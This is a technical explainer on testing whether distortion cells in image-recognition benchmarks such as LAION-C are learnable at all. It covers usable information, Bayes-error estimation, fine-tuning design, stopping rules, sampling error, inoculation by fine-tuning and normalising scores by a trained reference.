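Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so an encrypted text has the same mutual information with a label as the plain text. But a model that can't break the code can use almost none of that information to predict the label.

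Bayes accuracy also doesn't measure how hard the information is for a classifier to use. If a distortion encrypted every picture reversibly, Bayes accuracy wouldn't change, but an ordinary image classifier would remain near chance however long it trained. So a failed fine-tuning run, even a very thorough one, can't prove that the information is gone.

Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a family of models, V, such as all the weight settings of one network. Each model in the family gives every class a probability. The model is charged −log₂ p bits for a picture, where p is the probability it gave to the correct class. If p is 1 the charge is zero, and it grows as p shrinks. Then

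usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average charge that any model in V can achieve when it sees the pictures, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without them. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a real network it can be much smaller. Processing the input can also increase it, as decryption does, whereas no processing can increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* gives a milder case than encryption: *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models learn more easily from embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a language model represents text, than from short word sequences.

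*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) turns this definition into a procedure with two fine-tuning runs. You fine-tune one copy of a model on the inputs and labels, and a second copy on the same labels with every input left blank. You then run both on held-out data and subtract the first copy's average log loss from the second's. For a LAION-C cell, the second copy would learn only that the 16 classes are equally common, so its log loss would be 4 bits per picture. The usable information would be 4 bits minus the first copy's average log loss.

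This procedure uses the model's confidence as well as its answers. Consider a model that is right on 90% of the pictures. If it always gives its answer a probability of 90% and splits the rest evenly over the other 15 classes, it extracts 3.14 bits, exactly the Fano minimum. If it always gives its answer 99% instead, it extracts only 2.93 bits, because the procedure penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A model that is justifiably more confident on easy pictures than on hard ones extracts more than 3.14 bits.

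Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the effect of confidence when they fine-tuned four language models on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. By the tenth pass through the training data, the estimate of usable information was at its lowest for all four, while accuracy on the test set was only slightly below its peak. The models had become less sure of the right answers well before they began to give wrong ones. When the goal is to measure signal in bits, training should therefore stop earlier than accuracy alone would suggest.

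The procedure also assumes that the training data and the held-out data follow the same distribution. A model fine-tuned on the benchmark's distortions roughly meets that condition and an untuned one does not, so only the fine-tuned model can be used to estimate how much usable information a cell contains. The LAION-C model seems to have learned all 30 cells at once, which makes the estimate for any single cell less exact. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the average for one slice of the data isn't strictly the usable information of that slice, because the model was optimised for the whole mixture. A model trained only on Stickers at level 5 might extract more from that cell.

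Usable information is close to what "learnable signal" means here. It depends on both the cell and the family of models, so a low fine-tuned score reflects the two together. The family depends on choices such as whether training updates the whole network or only its last layer. If training goes badly, the estimate can also be lower than the family's true figure.

### Estimating the ceiling without fine-tuning

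A fine-tuned score gives a lower bound on the Bayes accuracy, but not an upper bound. Showing that Stickers at level 5 is unsolvable would require another method, such as estimating the Bayes error, which statisticians have worked on for decades.

One of the oldest uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test picture the label of the most similar training picture. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, with unlimited training data, this rule's error R also limits the Bayes error from below. For 16 classes the limit is

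Bayes error ≥ R / (1 + √(1 − 16R/15)).

If R were 30%, the Bayes error would be at least 16.4%, so the Bayes accuracy would lie between 70% and 83.6%. Fine-tuning can't give both an upper and a lower bound like this. However, these bounds are guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data. With a finite sample, the nearest training picture may be quite unlike the test picture, which can make R and the estimated lower bound on the Bayes error far too high.

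Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on six real datasets of images and text. Since the true Bayes error of such data is unknown, they replaced a known fraction of the labels with random ones, which raises the Bayes error by an amount given by a simple formula. They then checked whether each estimate rose accordingly. No estimator gave both the best upper bound and the best lower bound. On a set of Yelp reviews, logistic regression, an ordinary trained classifier, gave a much tighter upper bound than the nearest-neighbour rule. Earlier comparisons had mostly used synthetic data. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) also uses synthetic data, and it offers minimum sample sizes for different numbers of input features. But Renggli and colleagues doubt that results on synthetic data carry over to real data.

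They also found that on real data every estimator needed the inputs converted into a more convenient form first, usually by a pre-trained network. This is a serious problem for a distortion benchmark, because a network not trained on Vertical Lines may discard the details that identify the object. The estimator would then measure the Bayes error of the network's output rather than that of the pictures. To avoid this, you would have to adapt the network to the distortion, which means fine-tuning again.

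Other estimators work from the overlap between the classes' probability distributions. In *Learning to Benchmark*, Noshad, Xu and Hero (2019) estimate the Bayes error itself, rather than a bound, without training a classifier. If the distributions are smooth enough, the mean squared error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. Theisen and colleagues object that most methods of this type need on the order of (1/ε)^d samples, where d is the number of input values and ε is the size of the neighbourhoods in which the method compares the classes. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and an image of LAION-C's size has 150,528. Even for the smaller image, a coarse ε of 1/2 would require about 2^3072 samples.

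Theisen and colleagues' own estimator avoids this by fitting a normalizing flow to the real images and computing the flow's exact Bayes error. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the flow fits the images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the estimated Bayes error was 2.46%, although the best classifier of the time already had an error of 0.3%. On six of their eleven datasets, the estimate was higher than the best known error, in some cases by a margin small enough to be noise. The method also needed so much memory that they used no images larger than 32 × 32.

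*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) takes a third approach, estimating the Bayes error from soft labels alone, without a model or the images. Soft labels record how probable each class is for each image. With two classes, if an image belongs to the first with probability c, even the best classifier is wrong about it with probability min(c, 1 − c). Averaging this probability over all images gives an estimate of the Bayes error. In practice, c can be the share of human labellers who chose the first class.

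The human shares have to match the true probabilities, and for degraded images they often don't. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) discuss labels that people gave to CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. When those labels are reduced to two classes, animals and everything else, the estimated Bayes error is higher than the 0.05% test error of a vision transformer, because people were unsure about images that the network could tell apart. Ushio and colleagues correct the soft labels with a calibration step, which works as long as the labels rank the images in the right order. They leave the extension to more than two classes for future work.

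Human labels would be an even worse guide to LAION-C, where the best models beat the best person by a wide margin on Stickers, Geometric Shapes and Luminance Checkerboard. The existing human data couldn't be used anyway, because Li and colleagues collected only one response per distorted picture. That means c is always 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero however distorted the picture is.

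## Choosing the model, the data and the training

A fine-tuned score is a lower bound on the Bayes accuracy, so a better training run gives a tighter bound. Anyone running the check can therefore use almost anything that raises the score, including a larger model, more data or a separate model for each distortion. The exceptions are training on the test images and choosing settings by their test scores. Either can lift the score above what the model would get on new images, and the score is then no longer a valid lower bound.

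### Which images to distort

The training images should show the same classes as the test images and come from a similar source. This was easy for LAION-C because ImageNet has separate training and validation photographs. A designer without a separate set of training images may have to make one. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, built the benchmark SquintBench from 1,076 real images, mostly profile photos, with text hidden in their coarse structure. People can read this text by squinting or stepping back. For training, they generated 3,489 artificial images of the same kind. A mismatch between artificial and real images does not invalidate the lower bound.

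If a distortion pastes in other pictures, as Stickers does, those pictures should come from outside the test set too. Removing near-copies of test photographs from the training set also helps.

Most distortions have a random part, such as the positions of the stickers. You can distort each training picture once and store the result, or make a new draw every time the picture comes up. Fresh draws work like extra data. If each draw leaves a random 10% of a picture visible, ten draws together reveal about 65% of it, while a stored copy shows the same 10% ten times. A stored copy also lets a large network memorise a picture by its noise pattern.

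Stored copies are easier to share and repeat, and they save time when the distortion is slow to compute, as with Mosaic, which has to find a matching photograph for every tile. Stored copies can work well when there are enough photographs, as they did in the pixel experiment by Hooker and colleagues. Fresh draws probably matter most when photographs are scarce. If a distortion has no random part, such as a photographic negative, fresh draws and stored copies are the same.

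### Severity levels, distortions and clean pictures

Training on all severity levels is a sensible start. A model may learn to ignore stickers in a picture with 100 of them, and then do the same in a picture with 600. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) gives some evidence that this kind of learning carries over to harder settings. GPT-4o, fine-tuned to find a target shape among up to 49 distracting shapes, also improved on pictures with 50 to 99. If some cells still score low, you can continue training on those cells alone. For LAION-C, the obvious candidates are levels 4 and 5 of Stickers.

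Training a single model for all distortions takes less compute than training one for each, but its training is divided among them. For LAION-C, one model per distortion would take six training runs, and one per cell would take 30. Separate models are legitimate here because the question is whether some classifier can solve a given cell. They can also be combined into one classifier. Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam had earlier built a network that identifies the distortion in a picture and passes the picture to a model trained on that distortion.

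Clean pictures in the training mix help a model keep its original skills, but they take up training time and do not help show that a distorted cell is solvable. A sharp drop in performance on clean inputs is still a useful sign that training has damaged the model. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct transcriptions, its score on questions about ordinary documents fell from 95.9 to 64.7. A modest share of clean pictures guards against this, and mildly distorted pictures also help.

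### The starting model

A pretrained model needs far fewer distorted images than one trained from scratch. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the starting model can matter, using 23 visual puzzles, some of which ask whether two shapes are the same. Kim, Ricci and Serre had trained networks of up to six layers on such puzzles with a million images, and the networks did poorly on the same-different ones. Other researchers took this as a sign that networks without feedback connections could not learn the task. Funke and colleagues then took a ResNet-50, which also has no feedback connections, pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it with 28,000 images. It reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles. This network was both deeper and pretrained, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped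 more.

Training from scratch has the advantage that the network learns only from the images you give it, whereas a model trained on billions of web pictures may already have seen the undistorted test photographs. But training from scratch well requires a dataset on the scale of ImageNet. With a few thousand images, starting from a pretrained model is the only realistic choice.

You also have to decide which parts of the model to train. Peng and colleagues tested this choice on Qwen3.5-9B, which has a vision part that encodes the image and a language part that writes the answer. They scored its transcriptions from 0 to 100 by their similarity to the correct text.

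| Parts trained | Score on SquintBench |
|---|---|
| None | 26.5 |
| Language part only | 29.3 |
| Vision part only | 71.1 |
| Both | 88.6 |

Training only the language part is a common way to save memory, but an experimenter who did so might have concluded that the text was unreadable, even though people scored 98.6 on the same images. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025), which covers simple perception tasks, also reports the best results from tuning the visual and multimodal parts together.

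The training method also matters. With both parts trained, ordinary fine-tuning on the correct transcriptions reached 72.5. The 88.6 came from a method that uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher is given the correct answer and a shrunken view of the picture, in which the text is easier to read. The model being trained is given only the original picture and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each piece of text.

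### When to stop

Training should continue until the score stops rising on a validation set of distorted images, separate from both the training data and the benchmark. Peng and colleagues reserved 1,045 validation examples from the same mixture as their training data. If a photograph appears under several distortions, all its versions must go in either the training set or the validation set. Otherwise, the validation set will include photographs that the model has trained on.

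It is better to watch the measure you will report than the training loss. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes a model that learned to write out solutions to puzzle levels. Its validation loss fell steadily from 1.38 to 1.17, normally a sign of progress, but the share of new levels it solved also fell, from 7.0% to 3.0%. The researchers kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest validation success.

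Choosing settings on the benchmark itself would inflate the score. If you tried 20 equally good settings and reported the best result, luck would add about 1.4 points on average, assuming 4,368 test pictures, accuracy near 50% and independent errors. With 100 test pictures, it would add about 9. The real inflation is smaller because the models trained with each setting are tested on the same pictures and tend to get the same ones wrong, but choosing the settings on a separate validation set avoids the problem.

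### A failed attempt: ten breeds of dog

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, wanted to know whether networks do badly on distorted images because the images have lost information. They used ten dog breeds from ImageNet and two distortions, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, each at five levels. They used 250 photographs for training (25 per breed), 50 for validation and 200 for testing. They blurred half of the test photographs and added noise to the other half.

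They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet and replaced the last layer of each with one for the ten breeds. After training that layer on clean photographs, they fine-tuned separate copies on blur and on noise. In every training batch, half the pictures were clean and half had a random amount of distortion.

Fifteen people recruited online took the same test. They first looked through the training photographs, and could look at them again while answering. They averaged 92.9% on clean validation pictures, and the networks did about as well on clean pictures. Fine-tuning raised the networks' accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures, but it stayed well below the people's accuracy.

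People could name the breed from the same pixels, so the information was not lost. Without the human scores, the networks' results would have suggested that it was. Dodge and Karam suggested that the human visual system represents images more robustly than networks do, but they also noted that people have earlier experience of blur and noise, whereas each fine-tuned network had only 250 photographs to learn from. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a much larger amount of distorted data beat people on similar distortions, so the earlier result was due to the training rather than the images.

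To save time in this experiment, Dodge and Karam also showed each picture at its strongest distortion first and, if the answer was right, counted it as correct at every milder level without testing it again. Someone who guessed at random each time would score 10% at the strongest level but 41% at the mildest, because they would have had five chances to guess right. The same rule applied to people and networks. A solvability check should test every level separately so that the chance score is the same at each.

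### A rule for low scores

You can call a cell unsolvable only once more data, longer training and larger models have stopped raising the score. You might double the number of training images, then double the number of passes over them, then move to the next larger model. If none of these changes raises the validation score by more than the variation between repeated runs, the score has levelled off.

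All three need to be tried. Kim, Ricci and Serre's six-layer networks still failed after training on a million images, and a larger network trained on 250 photographs may fail just as badly. The increases also have to be large. In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, 10 training examples gave modest gains, while 100 and 1,000 gave substantial ones, so comparing only 0 with 10 would have underestimated how much training could help.

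Training accuracy helps show which change to try first. A model that does well on its training images but poorly on validation images probably needs more data or fresh random draws. If a model can't fit its training images, more of the same data is unlikely to help, and the cause may be the learning rate, the frozen layers or the type of model.

*Time Blindness* (2025) reports a failure of the latter kind. Its benchmark, SpookyBench, has 451 videos in which each frame looks like noise. A word or an object appears only when the video plays, because the noise inside its outline moves differently from the noise around it. People identified about 98% of these words and objects. The researchers fine-tuned two video-language models on 400 such videos for up to 30 passes, and both stayed at 0% accuracy. They also trained two vision models, V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3, only to detect whether a clip contained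 moving foreground noise. The loss stayed around 0.7, which is what a model gets by assigning each answer a 50% probability.

The researchers then computed the motion between frames with a standard algorithm and drew the edges of the moving regions onto the videos. Qwen2-VL-7B's score rose from 0% to 51.5% without any fine-tuning on these videos, and GPT-4o's rose from 0% to 59.1%. So a short program combined with an existing model could solve more than half of the videos. The gain was almost entirely on words and still objects. On moving scenes, the two models scored only 1.8% and 3.5%, while people scored 94%.

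The result with drawn edges shows that the models fail to extract the motion themselves. The researchers conclude that such models are fundamentally unable to process information that exists only in motion, but 400 videos are too few to show that they could never learn to do it. A solvability check should also include changes to the input when more training has no effect.

For tasks more complex than naming an object, it is also worth varying the training target. *Lost in the Grid* trained the same parts of a model on 20,000 puzzle images with the same schedule, changing only the answers the model had to learn. When the answers described the board, the model's accuracy at locating things on it rose from 23.3% to 90.8%, and its success on mazes rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. When the answers were complete solutions, locating accuracy ended at 2.9% and maze success at 11.1%. Training only on complete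 solutions would have given no hint that the model could learn to read the images.

Even a score that has stopped rising does not prove that a cell is unsolvable. A fair conclusion is "We could not solve this cell with these models and this much data", which lets readers judge how hard the attempt was.

### Is a small specialist network enough?

Some recent benchmarks for multimodal models, which take both images and text, include a solvability check with a much smaller network. *HueManity* (Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2025) hides two characters in patterns of coloured dots, like the plates used to test for colour blindness. The characters form a number from 10 to 99 in the easier task, while in the harder one each can be any of 58 letters and digits, which gives 3,364 possible answers.

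They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 2,000 images for 30 passes, with one output for each character, and tested it on 1,000 other images per task. They also tested 16 people and nine multimodal models.

| | Numbers (%) | Letters and digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1, the best multimodal model tested | 33.6 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| People | 99.4 | 93.3 |

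Fine-tuning on the test distortions settles whether the images are solvable, even though the network is small and old, and it needs little enough compute for almost any benchmark designer to run. Grover and colleagues tested the nine multimodal models in May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but the solvability result remains valid as newer models appear.

The ResNet-50 result does not show that a multimodal model could learn the task. Grover and colleagues tested this separately by fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The model scored 0% on the dot patterns, and its accuracy on the same characters in plain black and white fell from 80% to 0%. The researchers suggest that the cause may be a deep limit of the architecture.

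The evidence for that is weak. Gemma was trained on 500 images three times each, or 1,500 in total, while the ResNet-50 processed 60,000. The collapse on plain characters also suggests that the training went wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on a sample of 100 number images rose from 18% to 39% when the researchers shrank the images, so at least one multimodal model could use more of the signal than its first score suggested. SquintBench, which also hides text in images, is a better test of whether multimodal models can learn such a task. Untuned models from 2026 still do badly on it (Claude Opus 5 scores 22.3 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3), but the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B reached 88.6 after thorough training.

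A linear probe is an even smaller check. It leaves the model unchanged and fits a weighted sum of the numbers that the vision part produces. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) uses one to study how vision-language models judge the slant of a textured surface. The models judge it poorly, yet probes on the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B recovered between 83% and 99% of the variation in slant, depending on how the researchers defined slant. A successful probe shows that the image contains the information and that the information is still present at the layer the probe reads.

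A failed probe may only mean that the frozen network discards the information or stores it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Peng and colleagues fitted probes to recognise individual hidden characters. They measured how often a probe ranked a picture containing a given character above one without it, where guessing gives 50%. For Chinese characters, the best result on the same pictures rose from 72% before the network was fine-tuned to 98% afterwards.

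A small network or a probe is a good first attempt, because a high score shows that the task can be solved. A low score is inconclusive until more data, longer training and a larger model have been tried. Finding out whether the kind of model under test could learn the task requires training a model of that kind.

### Sampling error and repeated runs

The score in a cell depends partly on which pictures happen to be in the test set. For accuracy p on n independent test pictures, the 95% margin of error is approximately

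margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A LAION-C cell has 4,368 pictures, so the margin of error is about 1.5 points either way at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy moves towards 0% or 100%.

| Test | Pictures | Margin at 50% (points) | Margin at 90% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set, used by Hooker and colleagues | 50,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| One LAION-C cell | 4,368 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| One HueManity task | 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
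| One blur or noise level in Dodge and Karam | 100 | 9.8 | 5.9 |

Li and colleagues chose the size of LAION-C so that a difference of 3 points between two models would be statistically significant. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a margin of about 2.1 points on the difference between two models near 50% in one cell if their errors are independent.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that gets none of 1,000 pictures right would have a margin of zero, although its true accuracy might be slightly above 0%. Grover and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from 0% to about 0.4%. The five severity levels of a LAION-C distortion show the same photographs, so an average over them isn't based on 21,840 independent pictures.

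None of this accounts for the variation between training runs with the same settings, which comes from differences in the order of the pictures and the random draws. In the pixel experiment by Hooker and colleagues, the reported spread over five runs was only 0.13 points, smaller than the sampling error. But those networks were trained on more than a million images, and fine-tuning on a small set can be much less stable. Three to five runs would give a rough idea of the spread. Repeated runs might also have explained the mismatch between the two LAION-C tables.

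It is best to report the mean and range of the runs. You can use the best run for the lower bound, provided you pick it by its validation score.

### What to report

- The source and number of the training images, and how you kept test photographs and near-copies out.
- The distortion code, the share of training images for each distortion and severity level, the share of clean images, and whether you stored one copy or made fresh draws.
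- The starting model, its pretraining data and the parts you trained.
- The learning rate, batch size, number of passes and stopping rule.
- The validation set and all the settings you compared on it.
- For every cell, the untuned score, the fine-tuned score, chance and the number of test pictures.
- The number of runs, with their mean and range.
- For every low-scoring cell, the training accuracy and the effect of more data, longer training and a larger model.

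## Reading the result beside clean, untuned and human accuracy

To interpret the fine-tuned score in a cell, you need the model's clean accuracy and its untuned score. A fine-tuned score of 90% means a lot if the model scored 19% before fine-tuning, but very little if it scored 89%. Human scores help too, because people can sometimes recognize a picture that a badly trained model can't.

### Splitting the drop in one cell

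Call the clean accuracy before fine-tuning C, the untuned score in the cell U and the fine-tuned score F. The distortion costs the untuned model C − U points, which you can split in two:

C − U = (F − U) + (C − F).

Fine-tuning recovers F − U points and leaves C − F unrecovered. For Vertical Lines at level 5, C is 99.8%, U is 19.4% and F is 90.0%. The untuned model loses 80.4 points, and fine-tuning recovers 70.6 of them. For Mosaic at level 5, the untuned model loses 85.1 points, and fine-tuning recovers only 33.0. The untuned scores in these two cells are less than 5 points apart, so on those scores alone the cells would seem about equally hard.

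The next table gives the same split for some other cells in the reliable rows of the LAION-C breakdown.

| Cell | Points lost | Recovered | Not recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitched, level 5 | 52.7 | 46.3 | 6.4 | 88% |
| Vertical Lines, level 5 | 80.4 | 70.6 | 9.8 | 88% |
| Luminance Checkerboard, level 5 | 43.2 | 35.9 | 7.3 | 83% |
| Mosaic, level 3 | 64.0 | 52.9 | 11.1 | 83% |
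| Mosaic, level 4 | 85.5 | 55.3 | 30.2 | 65% |
| Mosaic, level 5 | 85.1 | 33.0 | 52.1 | 39% |

On Mosaic, the untuned model loses almost the same number of points at level 5 as at level 4, because its accuracy at level 4 is already fairly close to chance. The fine-tuned score still falls by 22 points between the two levels. The fine-tuned score can therefore show the effect of extra severity once the untuned score is too low to fall much further.

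For Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the untuned scores at single levels are unreliable, so you can split only the average loss into the part fine-tuning recovers and the part it doesn't. Fine-tuning recovers 25.4 of the 35.4 points the untuned model loses on Geometric Shapes, and 42.8 of the 75.2 it loses on Stickers.

The unrecovered part reflects both lost information and imperfect training, so a better training run could shrink the 52.1 points on Mosaic. A small share may be unrelated to the distortion, because fine-tuning lowered the model's clean accuracy by 0.6 points and could have caused a similar loss on distorted pictures.

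The recovered part depends on the starting model. On Stickers, the untuned ViT-Huge averages 24.6%, and the untuned EVA-G averages 53.4%. If fine-tuning raised both to 67.4%, it would recover 42.8 points for ViT-Huge and 14.0 for EVA-G on the same images. A large recovered part therefore means that the distortion was unfamiliar to that particular model.

The recovered share can mislead when the drop is small. On Luminance Checkerboard at level 1, the untuned model's accuracy drops by 0.1 points and fine-tuning lowers it by another 0.1, so the recovered share is −100%. It is safer to report the points and add the share only where the drop is large.

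### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Researchers who work on text have run a similar check. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, studied challenge datasets, which alter the inputs of an existing test so that models fail while people still do well. They wanted to know whether a failure came from the model or from gaps in the data it had trained on. The name compares the challenge data to a germ, which the model meets in a small dose. (*Inoculation Prompting*, the title of a 2025 paper, refers to something else: eliciting a trait in a language model during training so that it does not appear later.)

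The method needs an original dataset and a challenge dataset, each with its own training and test examples. You train a model on the original data and measure it on both test sets. The difference is the performance gap. You then continue training on a small number of challenge examples and measure both test sets again. Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The gap closes and the original score holds. The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model had no trouble once it saw a few examples.
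- Neither score changes. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of a fundamental weakness in the model.
- The original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two datasets conflict in some way, for example because a cue that predicts the answer in one doesn't predict it in the other.

They tried this on five "stress tests" that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues had built for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. They also used Adversarial SQuAD, a reading test by Robin Jia and Percy Liang that adds a misleading sentence to each passage.

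| Challenge dataset | What it does to the text | Gap after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | Almost closes | Holds |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | Almost closes | Holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | Hardly changes | Holds |
| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" five times to the premise | Hardly changes | Holds |
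| Numerical reasoning | Uses sentence pairs about quantities | Closes | Falls substantially |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Adds a misleading sentence to the passage | Closes by about 60% | Falls |

On the word overlap and negation tests, a network called ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap after fine-tuning on only 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of its original training data. Its low scores before fine-tuning came mostly from unfamiliarity with the added phrases, so they weren't good evidence that ESIM couldn't understand negation.

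Numerical reasoning shows why the original score matters. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples, and a second network needed 750. Neither is likely to have learned arithmetic from so few. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on this dataset. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and the right answer for 95% of those is "neutral", so always answering "neutral" to them gets a third of the dataset right without any calculation. A network that picks up such a rule will misapply it to ordinary sentences, which probably explains the fall in the original score.

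On Adversarial SQuAD, fine-tuning on 400 examples closed more than 60% of the gap for one reading network, but its original score dropped by 7%. The misleading sentence always comes last, so the network could have learned to ignore the last sentence, which would lower its score when that sentence contains the answer. An uneven mix of answers can have the same effect. In another of Naik's stress tests, every correct answer is "contradiction", so a model that learns to give only that answer scores 100%.

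The failures are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues stopped training when the score on original validation data had not improved for five passes, which keeps the model from forgetting its first task but may end training while the challenge score is still rising. They also deliberately used few examples, so the spelling result shows only that ESIM didn't learn to cope with misspellings from that much data. A version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter did no better, so how the network represents whole words is not the only obstacle. On length mismatch, ESIM's gap was only 2.5 points, so there was little to recover.

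The three outcomes don't cover the case where a distortion removes information needed to answer. Liu and colleagues could leave this case out because people can still answer their altered questions. For example, a reader who sees "ordets" understands "orders". People may not be able to recognize an object in an image when 93% of it is covered. If fine-tuning doesn't change accuracy on such images, the cause may be missing information as well as a weakness in the model.

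On LAION-C, accuracy on clean images corresponds to the original score, and it hardly falls after fine-tuning. The Vertical Lines result therefore looks much like the word overlap result, since the gap nearly closes with almost no loss of clean accuracy. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the fine-tuning data may have included clean images. A model that is still trained on clean images can stay accurate on them while learning rules that work only on distorted ones.

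Later uses of the method had mixed results. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that checks statements against tables from Wikipedia. They edited the statements and tables in ways that should change the answer predictably, and the model often failed. Fine-tuning on edited examples didn't fix this and lowered overall performance. A lower score on the standard test is hard to interpret here, because some of the original score may have come from the wording of the statements. A model that saw only the statements scored 60.5% on that test, against 74.9% for the full model. Training that discourages reliance on wording could lower the score while improving the model's reasoning.

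*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) proposes changes to the method to address the fall in the original score on question answering. For large language models, which are expensive to fine-tune, *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (2023) instead uses a prompt that describes the alterations and includes some examples. Prompt space is limited, so longer descriptions leave room for fewer examples. A high score from prompting is as good a proof of solvability as one from fine-tuning. A low score is weaker evidence of difficulty, because a few examples in a prompt teach a model much less than training does.

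### Dividing by a trained reference

You can also divide a model's score by the score of a model trained on the same distortion, rather than subtracting one from the other. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) does this for adversarial attacks, which are distortions that a program adjusts to each picture and each model to cause a wrong answer. Its Fog attack, for example, searches for the pattern of fog that most increases the tested network's error. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which a network is trained on pictures that the attack keeps adjusting against it.

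For each attack A, they chose six sizes, from weak to strong, and defined a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR(A) = 100 × (Acc₁ + … + Acc₆) / (ATA₁ + … + ATA₆).

Acc₁ to Acc₆ are the accuracies of the model under test at the six sizes. ATA₁ to ATA₆ are reference accuracies from ResNet-50 networks trained against the same attack. Each is the best accuracy any of those networks achieved at that size, even if the network was trained at a different size. *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), OpenAI's short account of the work, explains that a score near 100 means performance comparable to that of a defence built with advance knowledge of the attack.

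On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the six reference accuracies add up to 449.6 for Fog and 356.2 for JPEG, an attack that alters the image's compressed form. If a model averages 30% accuracy against each attack, its own six accuracies for that attack add up to 180.

| | Fog | JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the reference | 74.9% | 59.4% |
| Average accuracy of the model under test | 30% | 30% |
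| UAR of the model under test | 40.0 | 50.5 |

The same 30% accuracy gives a higher score against JPEG because even networks trained on JPEG do worse on it. The division corrects for attacks of different strengths. The mean corruption error from ImageNet-C has a similar purpose, but its reference, AlexNet, was not trained on the distortions, so it may do badly on pictures simply because they are unfamiliar.

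Adding up the accuracies across sizes before dividing also limits the effect of sizes where even the reference fails. At the largest JPEG size, the reference scores only 1.1%, about the chance level for 100 classes. That adds 1.1 to a total of 356.2, so a model loses almost nothing by failing there. If you averaged the six sizes' separate ratios instead, a model that scored 2.2% at the largest size by luck would get 200 for that size.

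Kang and colleagues averaged the UAR over six attacks. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training scored 14.0. Among networks trained against a single attack outside the six, the best scored 50.7, so on average it was about half as accurate as networks trained against the attack being tested.

On LAION-C, dividing by the fine-tuned score can change the order of the distortions. The untuned ViT-Huge averages 45.2% on Mosaic and 51.2% on Vertical Lines, so Mosaic looks harder. Dividing by the fine-tuned scores of 80.6% and 93.6% gives 56.1 and 54.7, so the untuned model does slightly better on Mosaic relative to what training achieves. On Stickers it gets only 36.5, so it remains weakest there after the correction.

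With few classes, it is worth subtracting chance accuracy from both numbers before dividing. Without this, random guessing on Stickers would score 6.25 / 67.4, or about 9 out of 100. With it, guessing scores zero and the untuned model's score falls from 36.5 to 30.0. The correction matters much less with 100 classes, where chance is 1%.

Because the score is a ratio to the reference, a poorly trained reference raises every model's score. An untuned model that beats the reference scores above 100, as ViT-Large would on Luminance Checkerboard, with 100.8. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping their ResNet-50 reference when testing other architectures. This makes scores comparable, but a larger network can then score higher simply because it is larger.

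They also used the trained networks to choose the range of sizes. The range begins where a trained network still does nearly as well as on normal pictures. It ends at the first size that pushes trained accuracy below 25% or produces pictures that confuse people. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they set the accuracy limit at 40%. On LAION-C, a 40% limit on the fine-tuned score would have ended Stickers at level 4.

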